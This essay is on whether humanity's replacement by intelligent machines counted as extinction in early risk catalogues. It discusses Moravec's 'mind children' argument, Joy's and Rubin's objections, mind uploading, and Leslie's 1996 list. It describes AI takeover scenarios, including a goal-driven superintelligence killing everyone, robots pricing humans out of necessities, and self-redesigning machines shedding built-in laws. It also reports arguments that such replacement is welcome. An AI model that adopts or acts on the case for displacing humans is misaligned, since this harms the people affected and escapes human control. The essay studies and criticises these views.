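# Whether humanity's replacement by intelligent machines counted as a catastrophe in early risk catalogues

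## Extinction, replacement and what a risk catalogue counts

A risk catalogue is a book or paper that lists and compares the ways in which humanity could end or come to ruin. Several appeared between the late 1970s and the 2000s, including ones by the science writer Isaac Asimov in 1979, the philosopher John Leslie in 1996 and the astronomer Martin Rees in 2003. Most entries, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, clearly belong because in the worst case people die and nobody comes after them. Writers disagreed about the possibility that intelligent machines might take over from humans, which would end the human species but not intelligence. Some called this extinction, some called it the next generation, and some thought the answer depended on what the machines were like.

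Catalogues of this kind could hardly have appeared much earlier. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that for most of Western history people believed humanity could not die out. The doctrine of the Great Chain of Being held that no link in God's creation could disappear, and Christian teaching held that the world would end in a different way. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists refuted the doctrine in the early 1800s, and Christian belief began to weaken among educated people later in the century. Humanity acquired the means to destroy itself later still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) judged in *Existential Risks* that before the mid-twentieth century the only significant threat to the whole species was probably a very rare comet or asteroid impact.

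Bostrom's list of sudden disasters starts with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, which he thought the most likely. It also includes nuclear war, engineered viruses, particle physics accidents, asteroids and a catch-all entry for anything unforeseen. He left out supernovae, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of human fertility because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

Replacement, in which no biological humans remain but intelligent machines carry on, is harder to include or leave out on such grounds, because the author has to decide what the catalogue is counting as well as how probable the outcome is. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) used two imagined cases to show that each of the obvious answers about what to count fails.

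If natural selection worked on humans for millions of years, it might produce a new species that was wiser, fitter and more altruistic than *Homo sapiens*. An author who counts the end of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe would have to include this outcome, even though it seems good. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. The Problem of Bad Extinction arises for an author who instead counts threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", the phrase in Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. The first human mind to run on a computer might be a copy of a religious extremist's. It could multiply, and the copies could build still more capable minds with the same beliefs, which would destroy humanity and prosper across the cosmos. The author would have to leave this outcome out, because intelligent life from Earth would still be flourishing.

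Torres tentatively proposed counting harm to the present population or to any future population that we care about. This gives the intended answer in both cases, but it assumes that we already know which future beings to care about, and anyone classifying replacement still has to work that out.

### What might have to survive

At least four things could matter here, and people who say that they want humanity to survive may have any of them in mind.

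Humanity is easiest to define as a species, which is extinct once its last member has died, whatever machines go on to do. It is less certain that the species is what people care about. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* lives on without complex language, art or science, and she suspects that many people would deny that humanity had survived. Even so, she concludes that human bodies belong in the definition of humanity, alongside reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that who does the science or sings the songs may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This argument will not persuade readers who feel no such kinship.

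Conscious experience is the second candidate. A being is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that being. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes a world exactly like ours, except that the people who go to work, write poetry and drink in bars have no inner life. Philosophers call such beings zombies. Many people who think about the far future would say this world contains nothing of value, because nobody in it enjoys or suffers anything.

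The third candidate is human values, meaning roughly what people care about, such as knowledge, beauty, fairness and affection. A successor, meaning any intelligent being that carries on after biological humans, could hold these values without embodying them itself. For example, a machine might work to fill the world with happiness but be unable to feel any.

The fourth is descent from us, usually by birth, though copying a brain or building a machine and teaching it might also qualify. Finneron-Burns discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each human generation starts from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick thought that the species would survive this but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would not. The biological line is unbroken in his example, so the missing part must be something like memory and shared knowledge, which a machine could in principle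 inherit.

### Five endings

These candidates usually come bundled together. The five imagined endings below pull them apart. None of them leaves any biological humans.

- Ending A: a large asteroid strikes the Earth and kills everyone, and no intelligent being remains.
- Ending B: people upload their minds to computers, and in time the last biological human dies.
- Ending C: humanity dwindles over the generations, without coercion, until nobody remains. Conscious machines that share many human values carry on.
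- Ending D: everything happens as in C, and the machines behave in the same way, but they feel nothing.
- Ending E: a machine kills everyone while pursuing an arbitrary goal.

Ending A is the simplest case and the only one with a natural record. Bostrom wrote that an asteroid would probably have to be more than 1 kilometre across to wipe out humanity, and more likely 3 to 10. He cited an estimate that a body at least 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years.

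An upload, as in ending B, is a mind that has moved from a biological brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. In Bostrom's account, which Finneron-Burns quotes, a successful transfer would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. In ending B, the transfer succeeds. For anyone who thinks a computer could only hold an unfeeling imitation of the person, B is a version of D.

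Ending E requires a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, because a weaker machine would be unlikely to defeat everyone. The machine need not be malicious. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematics problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a computer to work out the answer, killing the person who asked. Torres uses the stock example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and for which human bodies are a source of useful atoms.

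| Ending | Human species | Conscious experience | Human values | Line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asteroid | Ends | Ends | End | Ends |
| B: uploads | Ends | Continues | Continue | Continues, by copying |
| C: conscious machines | Ends | Continues | Many continue | Continues, if making counts |
| D: unfeeling machines | Ends | Ends | Guide behaviour, but nobody feels the benefit | Continues, if making counts |
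| E: arbitrary goal | Ends | Depends on the machine | End | Continues, if making counts |

The column for conscious experience does not count surviving animals. The human species ends in every row, so someone who cares only about the species has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, though they may well prefer one way of getting there. Endings C and D differ only in whether the machines feel anything, so comparing them tests how much consciousness matters. The column for descent shows that being made by humans is not enough to make a successor welcome, because humans made the machine in E just as they made the machines in C.

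Torres's 2023 article names some of these differences. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, which happens in all five endings. Final extinction occurs when the species disappears and leaves no successor, which happens only in A. Normative extinction occurs when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have. E is the standard example, and D is another for anyone who thinks value requires consciousness. What belongs in this category depends on who is using it, since someone who thinks a proper successor must have a human body would also include B and C.

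### Going extinct and being extinct

Ending E also differs from ending C in that everyone dies by violence, which the table does not record. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, a person can dread dying without dreading being dead, or the reverse.

Torres imagines asking two people whether human extinction from a pandemic would be bad. Both say yes. The first says so because some 8 billion people would suffer and die early. The second agrees, but thinks it may be far worse that a vast number of future people would never exist. The first person doesn't count that as a loss, because they think never existing harms nobody.

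Torres has built a classification of three positions on this disagreement: equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. On these views, endings A and E are appalling because they kill everyone alive at the time. Ending C may contain nothing to regret, provided that nobody suffers or dies early on the way. That condition might not hold, since people who know they belong to the last generations might despair. But if there is nothing to regret in C, the same is true of D. An equivalence view cannot rank one above the other as an extinction, because what the machines feel afterwards is not part of the process by which humans disappeared.

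Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold them still oppose killing anyone. People with these views would rank the five endings in quite different orders. A pessimist who thinks existence brings too much suffering has reason to prefer an empty planet to one full of conscious machines that may suffer too. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that the available resources can go to artificial beings with much better lives. His argument supports something like C, but not A.

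Further-loss views count the harm done in the process of going extinct, plus whatever the world loses by no longer having humans in it. On these views, who or what succeeds humanity can completely change how bad its extinction is.

### Parfit's 99% and 100%

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he wrote that most people believe the opposite. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of the history that humanity might have had.

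Torres writes that on both equivalence and further-loss views, such a war gets worse as more people die. When the last person dies, the badness levels off for an equivalence theorist but jumps for Parfit. Torres illustrates the jump with the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on this planet if humanity lasts another 10 million years. That is more than 60,000 times the number alive today.

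Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student populations. The participants thought that extinction needed preventing, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question concerned an animal species. Torres suggests that people concentrate on the immediate deaths. Surveys that ask only whether extinction would be bad cannot show whether people find it uniquely bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that human extinction within 100 years would be bad, and between 6.5% and 9.1% said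 it would be good. Participants could have answered "bad" whether they expected machines to succeed humanity or expected an empty planet.

Parfit's example was a nuclear war, after which nobody carries on. His step from the death of all humans to the loss of the whole future depends on that. In endings B to E every human has died and there is still a future of some kind, so a further-loss view has to ask how much of the loss the successors make up. One simple way to set out the sum is to let G stand for the harm of going extinct, H for the value that the human future would have had, and S for the value of the successors' future. The badness of the outcome is then

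G + (H − S).

In ending A there are no successors, so S is zero and Parfit's conclusion holds. In ending C, G may be close to zero and S may be close to H. If the machines live better lives than people would have, S exceeds H and the replacement may count as an improvement. In ending E, G is enormous and a solar system full of paperclips adds little or nothing to S, so E is about as bad as A.

This sum holds only if a machine's life can stand in for a human one, and not everyone who regrets the loss of the human future would agree that it can. Finneron-Burns holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, so in effect she sets S to zero in every row of the table.

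Those who accept the sum still have to say what would have made the lost future valuable. Parfit expected support from classical utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and from people who cared less about total happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Both groups could accept that the conscious machines of ending C make up for at least part of the loss. They would disagree about ending D, where unfeeling machines might go on proving theorems and composing music for millions of years. A utilitarian would see no value in this work, while someone who values the achievements themselves would have to decide whether a symphony that nobody hears with any feeling is still an achievement.

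## Moravec's case that robots would be humanity's children, and Joy's denial

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to replace humanity and did not regard this as a loss. He was not compiling a risk catalogue, but he matters to the dispute because he looked forward to the event that others listed as human extinction and argued for calling it something else.

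Moravec's own robots were far from able to replace people. Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, that the one Moravec had working in 1979 took five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its destination three times out of four.

### From the 1978 essay to *Robot*

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, estimated the brain's power at 40 trillion bits a second, based on 40 billion neurons that could each change state a thousand times a second. That was about a million times the power of the PDP-10, a computer that many researchers used. But the price of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s, and he thought that within twenty years a human-equivalent machine might cost no more than a year's salary.

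Such machines would threaten people even if benevolent, because the two would compete for the same ecological niche. The machines would cost less to keep than a human worker, never tire, and survive in space without air or warmth. Moravec thought nobody could opt out. A country that stopped developing technology would lose to the Soviet army or to its trading partners' industries. If the whole world stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would sooner or later kill everyone, because only a large and growing civilisation could detect and deal with such dangers.

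After arguing that machines would replace humanity, Moravec explained why he did not mind. He wrote that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" would inherit the universe. They would take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and could bring back a whole human community if the occasion arose. He reasoned that individual people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, and suggested that we should rejoice to see that culture become as robust as possible.

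These descendants take their name from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a future in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec wrote that this was "not oblivion". When Platt objected in 1995 that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied that he did not consider it a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, quotes a similar line from Moravec's next book, *Robot*, in which the machines "share our goals and values" and we can view them as "children of our minds".

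In 1978, Moravec described the machines mainly as carriers of human information. By the time of *Robot*, he also predicted that they would want what humans want, which is a much stronger claim.

### The argument from cultural descent

Moravec's reasoning has five steps:

1. Human culture already evolves outside the genes.
2. Machines will come to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.
3. Culture will then be able to carry on without human biology.
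4. Whatever carries on our culture is our offspring.
5. So when machines replace us, one generation gives way to the next, and this is not an extinction.

*Mind Children* contains the first three steps almost word for word. Moravec conveys the fourth, which turns the forecast into a judgement, mostly by his choice of nouns, such as "progeny" and "children".

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, compares genetic inheritance with culture, which evolves outside the genes. Evolution took about three billion years of blind trial and error to produce the roughly one billion bits of information in human DNA. Learning is faster because it changes the connections between cells and does not need a new body for every experiment. Language lets people pass discoveries to others who are not close relatives. So far, though, people have decided which parts of culture last. Songs,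 for example, survive because people enjoy singing them, and machines might not keep the same ones.

Moravec used more arithmetic to support his forecast that machines would learn to look after themselves. He estimated that the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he picked a factor in between, 10,000, and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had thought human equivalence might come by the mid-1980s, which it did not. The moral argument does not depend on the date, as long as machines eventually reach human equivalence.

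If they do, culture can carry on without people. That doesn't mean people will disappear, and Moravec's account of why they would changed over the years. In 1978 he wrote that machines would multiply faster than humans and leave them behind, though the number of humans would not necessarily fall. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagined the whole species in a long, comfortable retirement, supported by taxes from robot-run industries, while other machines developed freely in space. Two years later he told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want to use the Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

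*Robot* contains a harsher version. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to humans. Robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive up prices until people could not afford the necessities of life. Governments could prevent this by taxing the robots, perhaps for a long while.

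In the takeover that *Robot* describes, machines price humans out of food. This differs from ending C, in which humanity dwindles without coercion, and from how children normally treat their parents. In the sum G + (H − S), a takeover of this kind makes G, the harm of going extinct, very large, however well the successors live afterwards. Calling the successors our children does not reduce G, just as people do not usually think a killing less bad because the killer was the victim's son.

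Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the remark without Weizenbaum's reasons. Weizenbaum may have had in mind the picture of history as a contest in which superior kinds displace inferior ones. The comparison is unfair as a description of what Moravec wanted anyone to do, because he did not propose harming anybody. He told Platt that he was only suggesting that people should have a choice, starting with whether to buy a robot that cleans the house. But when Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. He also said that progress is "inflicted on people" as natural evolution is. Millions of people could each sensibly decide to buy a robot without any of them agreeing to the end of the species.

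The argument that machines would be our offspring because they carry our culture is weaker still. A museum can keep recordings of a people's songs after the last singer has died, but nobody would say that the people live on in the museum. Moravec's machines would also add to what they inherited, but a machine can use and extend human knowledge for purposes that no human shares. The machine in ending E might learn all its physics and engineering from human libraries, improve on both, and use the results to make paperclips, and it would still be as much a descendant of human culture as the machines in ending C.

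The comparison with children also implies things that cultural descent does not provide. Parents who are content for their children to outlive them usually expect those children to enjoy their lives and to care about some of the same things. Many parents would love a child who did neither, but they would not think that such a child made up for everything else they stood to lose. So a successor can be our child in Moravec's sense without being a welcome one. A plainer difference is that Moravec's machines would replace human children along with everyone else, whereas in an ordinary change of generation those children take over.

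Moravec's remaining argument is that refusing to be replaced would mean certain extinction. He compares replacement with ending A, the asteroid, and the argument would be strong if those were the only possibilities. People might instead build machines that watch for asteroids and remain under human control. Moravec dismissed this because he thought competition would not allow it, but that is a prediction and does not make the outcome good. The political scientist Charles Rubin develops this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), an essay for the journal The New Atlantis. Rubin accepts that humanity, like any individual, cannot count on lasting for ever. But he argues that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide, and he sees no reason to give up a struggle with machines before it has properly begun.

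### Moving a mind, neuron by neuron

Moravec had another argument that replacement would not mean the loss of anyone. He introduced it in 1978 as an alternative for people with "very egocentric world views", himself included, who wanted to explore the universe in person and not be upstaged by their own creations.

The patient lies awake in an operating theatre, beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that simulates the clump and gives the program the same inputs the neurons receive. The patient can press a button to switch between the neurons and the simulation. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons, leaves the simulation connected and moves on to the next clump. By the end, the whole mind is running on the computer, and the patient has not lost consciousness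 or even a train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one. In the *Mind Children* version, the surgeon works down through the brain layer by layer, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies.

Whether the patient has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) contrasts two views. According to body identity, a person is a particular body, so the mind in the computer is an impostor and the operation has killed the patient. Moravec held the other view, pattern identity, according to which a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. In this view "the rest is mere jelly", so anything that preserves the process preserves the person.

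Moravec tested both views of identity on an imaginary matter transmitter, which scans a person, takes them apart atom by atom and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. A believer in body identity would say this kills the person, while Moravec considered it a way to travel. He held that if two receivers picked up the signal, both duplicates would be the original person, much as two printed copies of a sentence are the same message. They would become different people only as their experiences diverged, so killing one on arrival would destroy nobody, but killing one after a year of separate life would be murder. The duplicate about to be killed on arrival might object, but Moravec attributed such reluctance to an instinct left over from when each person existed in only one copy.

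The surgery is more persuasive than the transmitter because the patient doesn't seem to die at any point. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, thought this was the problem with it. The cerebral cortex works in subtle ways, he argued, and a patient might well not notice that a small part had stopped contributing. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient's mind would remain to notice anything, so awareness could fade away completely without the patient reporting a change.

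The button can reveal a fault in the simulation, but it cannot settle this question. If the simulation sends the same signals as the neurons did, it will move the patient's mouth the same way, and the patient will say that everything feels normal whether or not it does.

Rubin had a different doubt. Even if the patient woke up conscious in the machine, the new mind would think a thousand times faster, forget nothing and have other senses. Rubin compared it and the original person to an adult and a baby in an old photograph, whom the adult recognises only because somebody else has said who it is.

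Moravec conceded much of this. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Rubin quotes, he wrote that immortals would have to continually discard parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors, and that "we must die bit by bit". He expected each of us to become a completely changed being in time, with our present memories archived at best. In 1978 he had predicted that minds would trade memories so freely that people would remember mostly other people's experiences. By the standard of pattern identity, a person whose pattern has gone has not survived. Ending B, in which everyone uploads, would then slowly become something like ending C, with successors who descend from us but are no longer any of us. Moravec accepted this, and described the main benefit of mind transfer as a temporary comfort to sentimental individuals.

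The thought experiment supports ending B at most, and perhaps only its early years. It does not show whether the machines in endings C, D and E would be acceptable successors, because those machines did not start out as people. Moravec tended to treat the two cases as one. In the abstract of *The Age of Robots* he wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new. These are very different prospects for the people concerned. Only the argument from descent applies to those who refuse the surgery or cannot get it.

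Moravec offered the further consolation that robots might resurrect people. He told Platt that they were much more likely to do this than our biological children were, because machines with enough computing power could trace atomic events backwards in time and reconstruct all of human society. Penrose called the idea a total misconception, since no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to begin. Rubin asked why the robots would bother, since the love and curiosity that might tempt a human to revive the dead are human motives.

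### What the robots would value

Moravec assumed that the robots would start out with human values because humans would put them there. He told Platt that they would learn everything they know from people, and that their goals and methods would imitate human ones. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that people would build something like the whole body of corporate law, including provisions for human rights, into the minds of robot-run companies, as an elaborate version of the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Such companies would have no desire to cheat. Accident or malice might still occasionally produce a rogue, which the law-abiding companies would combine to suppress.

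These arrangements work only where human voters can adjust and enforce them. Moravec expected two kinds of free agent, both of which he called "Exes", to appear in space. Some would be research divisions whose parent companies on Earth had failed. Others would be former humans who had given up their legal rights and their place on Earth in return for permission to enhance themselves without limit. An Ex redesigns itself continually, and he accepted that the laws built into a former company would matter less and less as it did so.

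He still expected the Exes to behave decently. Nobody can foresee all the effects of changing a basic principle of conduct, so a careful Ex would keep time-tested principles in a sort of constitution that it rarely altered. Former humans would probably stay humane, since, as he put it, "why choose to become a psychopath?" An Ex could also remember its dealings with billions of others, so those with a reputation for honesty would find partners more easily than cheats.

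The argument from reputation is reasonable for dealings among Exes, since an Ex has a motive to treat others fairly if it will want to deal with them again. The argument is weaker for humans on Earth, who would have little to trade and no means of retaliating. Moravec himself wrote that an entity in space that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might happen routinely to people who waited too long before leaving Earth.

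Rubin argued that machines which design themselves have no need to keep anything of ours. Humans may still carry traces of a reptilian brain because evolution builds new parts on top of old ones, but a machine could remove whatever it disliked. He thought "prey" a likelier label than "parent" for an unsuccessful competitor. Moravec's better answer to his critics is that a sensible machine would hesitate to remove basic principles whose effects it did not fully understand, and Rubin's essay does not address this. Yet Moravec also held that the machines' constitutions would evolve, with Darwinian selection as the final arbiter. The principles that spread would be those that helped their owners last and multiply. Honesty might be among them, but it is harder to see why a love of music would be, or kindness to beings who could offer nothing in return.

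A defender of Moravec could point out that the values of biological descendants drift too. Humans a million years from now might care about things we would find repellent, and we would still call them our descendants. This is true, but it helps Moravec less than it seems to, because it shows that even descent by birth does not guarantee shared values, so descent is not what makes a distant descendant welcome.

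### Whether the robots would be conscious

In *Mind Children* Moravec wrote that he saw the beginnings of awareness in machines that model the world around them, and believed that this awareness would evolve into consciousness comparable with ours. He was less direct with Platt, saying that a robot that understands psychology could apply it to its own behaviour, and would then describe itself as disliking collisions or worrying about its owner's temper. He asked how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said that it was and seemed to be. Platt noted that this sidesteps the issue. Being unable to disprove that machines are conscious is weak support for thehope that they will be, if the whole future depends on the answer.

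Penrose complained that Moravec never told his readers that the matter was controversial. In his review he set out three positions, which lead to quite different endings:

- Consciousness arises from computation of the right kind, whatever the hardware. This is the view known as strong AI, and Moravec took it for granted. If it is correct, uploads and purpose-built machines could both be conscious, and endings B and C are possible.
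- A computer could imitate everything that the brain does, but the imitation would feel nothing. Penrose associated this view with the philosopher John Searle. If it is correct, B and C both turn out to be versions of D, and, in Penrose's words, "insentient robots" would rule the planet.
- Consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can even imitate. This was Penrose's own view. He inferred that computers would never achieve genuine understanding and that humans would continue to guide them.

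Penrose's own position implies a limit on what computers can do, so it becomes weaker each time a computer does something that had seemed to require understanding. His inference that people would stay in charge is also questionable, because a machine might outcompete people without understanding anything in his sense. Searle's position is without that limit. Unfeeling machines would behave exactly like conscious ones, so we could not tell from their behaviour which we had built. This makes it the more serious threat to Moravec's case, and it was the one Leslie would use in his 1996 catalogue against people who welcomed replacement.

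Moravec argued with both Penrose and Searle in print. He reviewed Penrose's later book *Shadows of the Mind* in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995) and answered Searle in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999). Searle's best-known argument imagines a person who conducts an intelligent conversation by following written rules, without understanding a word of it. Moravec replied that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of such a conversation. He argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on those notes, not in the person, who would be only a small part of the process.

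His account of inner experience builds on this. We attribute thoughts and feelings to other people because it helps us make sense of what they do, and we can usefully treat a sufficiently humanlike machine the same way. One of the abilities we attribute to people is the ability to make such attributions. A machine with that ability can attribute beliefs, feelings and consciousness to itself, whatever outsiders think of it, and for Moravec an inner life required nothing more.

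On Moravec's account, anything that attributes feelings to itself has them. A sceptic will object that a zombie, which behaves like a person but has no inner life, would attribute feelings to itself too, but Moravec's account implies that zombies are impossible. That rules out ending D as well. If the machines in D behave just like the ones in C, they attribute feelings to themselves and therefore have them.

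Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that, on this theory, the moving particles in a rock would also count as a mind under a suitably complicated interpretation. Moravec accepted that such minds might exist, but said we never meet them because the interpretations that would reveal them are too complex for us to manage. If so, even the asteroid in ending A would not rid the Earth of minds, because rocks would remain. This makes it hard to explain why the survival of consciousness should matter to anyone choosing between the endings.

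Moravec's case loses most of its appeal without his assumptions about values and consciousness, but its five steps still hold. The unfeeling machines in ending D carry on our culture as fully as the machines in C do, and the machine in E carries on at least our science. Since the five steps lead to the same conclusion about all three endings, they cannot explain why C is attractive.

Moravec had one other argument. He told Platt that humanity had already played out most of the interesting scenarios in its "soap opera", that the universe must hold possibilities far greater than we can imagine, and that expanding them was the most productive use of his time. Someone who values the growth of intelligence for its own sake might welcome the machines whatever they felt or wanted. But that person would have the same reason to welcome machines built on another planet, so there would be no need to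 call the machines our children.

### Joy's denial

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across *Robot* in the late 1990s and began trying out passages from it on his friends. His Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage about marsupials at length and calls it a textbook dystopia. Joy summed up Moravec's view as that robots will eventually succeed us and that humans clearly face extinction. Moravec would have agreed that robots will succeed us. The two men expected much the same events but disagreed about whether to call them extinction.

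In his article, Joy flatly contradicted *Mind Children* by writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children". The sentence comes from a paragraph about what he called the second dream of robotics, in which people gradually replace themselves with machines by downloading their minds, so he was most immediately addressing ending B. He asked what the chances were that a downloaded person would still be themselves, or even human, and thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand.

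If even uploads are not our children, machines that people design from scratch have a still weaker claim, so Joy's denial also covers C, D and E. He gave little argument for it. He seems to have judged by likeness, so a being whose life we could not recognise as human would not be one of ours, whatever it remembered. This test is so demanding that Torres's wiser and kinder species, which evolves from *Homo sapiens* over millions of years, might fail it too. But unlike Moravec's test, it explains why a person might look at a thriving machine civilisation, full of human science, and feel that nobody they cared about was in it.

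Joy also raised a more practical objection in the article. He had learned from a career of trying to build reliable software that people overestimate their ability to design things. He thought it arrogant to plan a "replacement species" when engineers had so much trouble making relatively simple things work. This objection applies to Moravec's assumption that the robots' goals would imitate ours, because engineers who set out to build the machines of ending C might mistakenly build those of ending E. Joy also worried that robots could copy themselves, so a single mistake might spread quickly.

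Joy put his fears to a friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, and asked in particular about humans merging with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Moravec had told Platt much the same. They may well be right, but people can also get used to a loss. Penrose's volunteer adapts fully even though their awareness fades a little with each clump of neurons replaced.

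Moravec had a chance to answer Joy in person in April 2000, the month Joy's article appeared, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a conference at Stanford on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, the writer Kevin Kelly, who took part, lists both men among the participants. In his talk, Moravec attributed apprehension about new technology largely to fear of change. He said that we know what we were and how to live that way, but we do not know what we will become. He compared the dangers with dynamite, which anyone can learn to make but societies have learned to live with. He said defences would evolve against engineered diseases and other new weapons, as immune systems had evolved against germs. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at essentially zero, because even a slight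 improvement lets one company grow at another's expense.

This was a reply to Joy's warnings about terrorism and accidents, and to any suggestion that research should stop. Moravec did not address Joy's denial that robots would be our children. That would have required him to say which likeness between parent and child he was relying on. He spent the rest of the talk on how robots had developed and where he expected them to go, from factory vehicles and vacuum cleaners to machines that could reason.

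## Leslie's 1996 catalogue and the question of conscious computers

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, included humanity's replacement by intelligent machines, which Moravec welcomed, on a list of ways humanity might end. In *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) devoted two chapters to the dangers and a third to their likelihood. In a fourth, he asked why anyone should want to prolong human history at all.

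Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, reproduced the list's headings in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), his review of the book for Times Higher Education.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; supernovae and other explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
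| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; some other technology that had become crucial to survival; a new big bang in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

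"Disasters connected with computers" come fourth among the nine man-made entries, and replacement was only one of the disasters Leslie had in mind. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a month before the book, Leslie also mentioned that computers control nuclear weapons to a degree kept secret from the public, and that important information systems might break down. He took breakdowns seriously. According to Smith's critical notice of the book, *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), Leslie cited in private correspondence a press report of forecasts that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash at the millennium and paralyse whole societies.

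Most of the entries are events that would kill everyone. An unwillingness to rear children is different, because it need not shorten anyone's life. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, reports Leslie's point that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate. Leslie counted this as a disaster, so he must have objected to something besides violent or early death. In Torres's terms, he held a further-loss view.

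Leslie felt inclined to say that the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained in Times Higher Education that this sidestepped the standard actuarial methods for combining several risks of death into one. The complaint is fair, but the separate probabilities were also guesses, so combining them would only have produced a guess that looked more exact. The book implies a 30% risk of extinction, but Leslie put it at 40% in his article, although the two appeared about a month apart.

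### Leslie's reply to those who welcomed replacement

Leslie wrote in the article that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several suggested that it might then be a good thing if computers replaced all of us, since they could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than humans. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this.

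Leslie did not name these people. He knew Moravec's *Mind Children*, which he had cited the year before in a review of a book by the cosmologist Frank Tipler. The argument he reports differs somewhat from Moravec's, which relied mainly on the machines' descent from human culture. Leslie's experts appealed instead to how good the machines' lives would be. Their argument is simpler, and it avoids the question of what makes a machine our child, because a computer's happiness would not depend on who built it.

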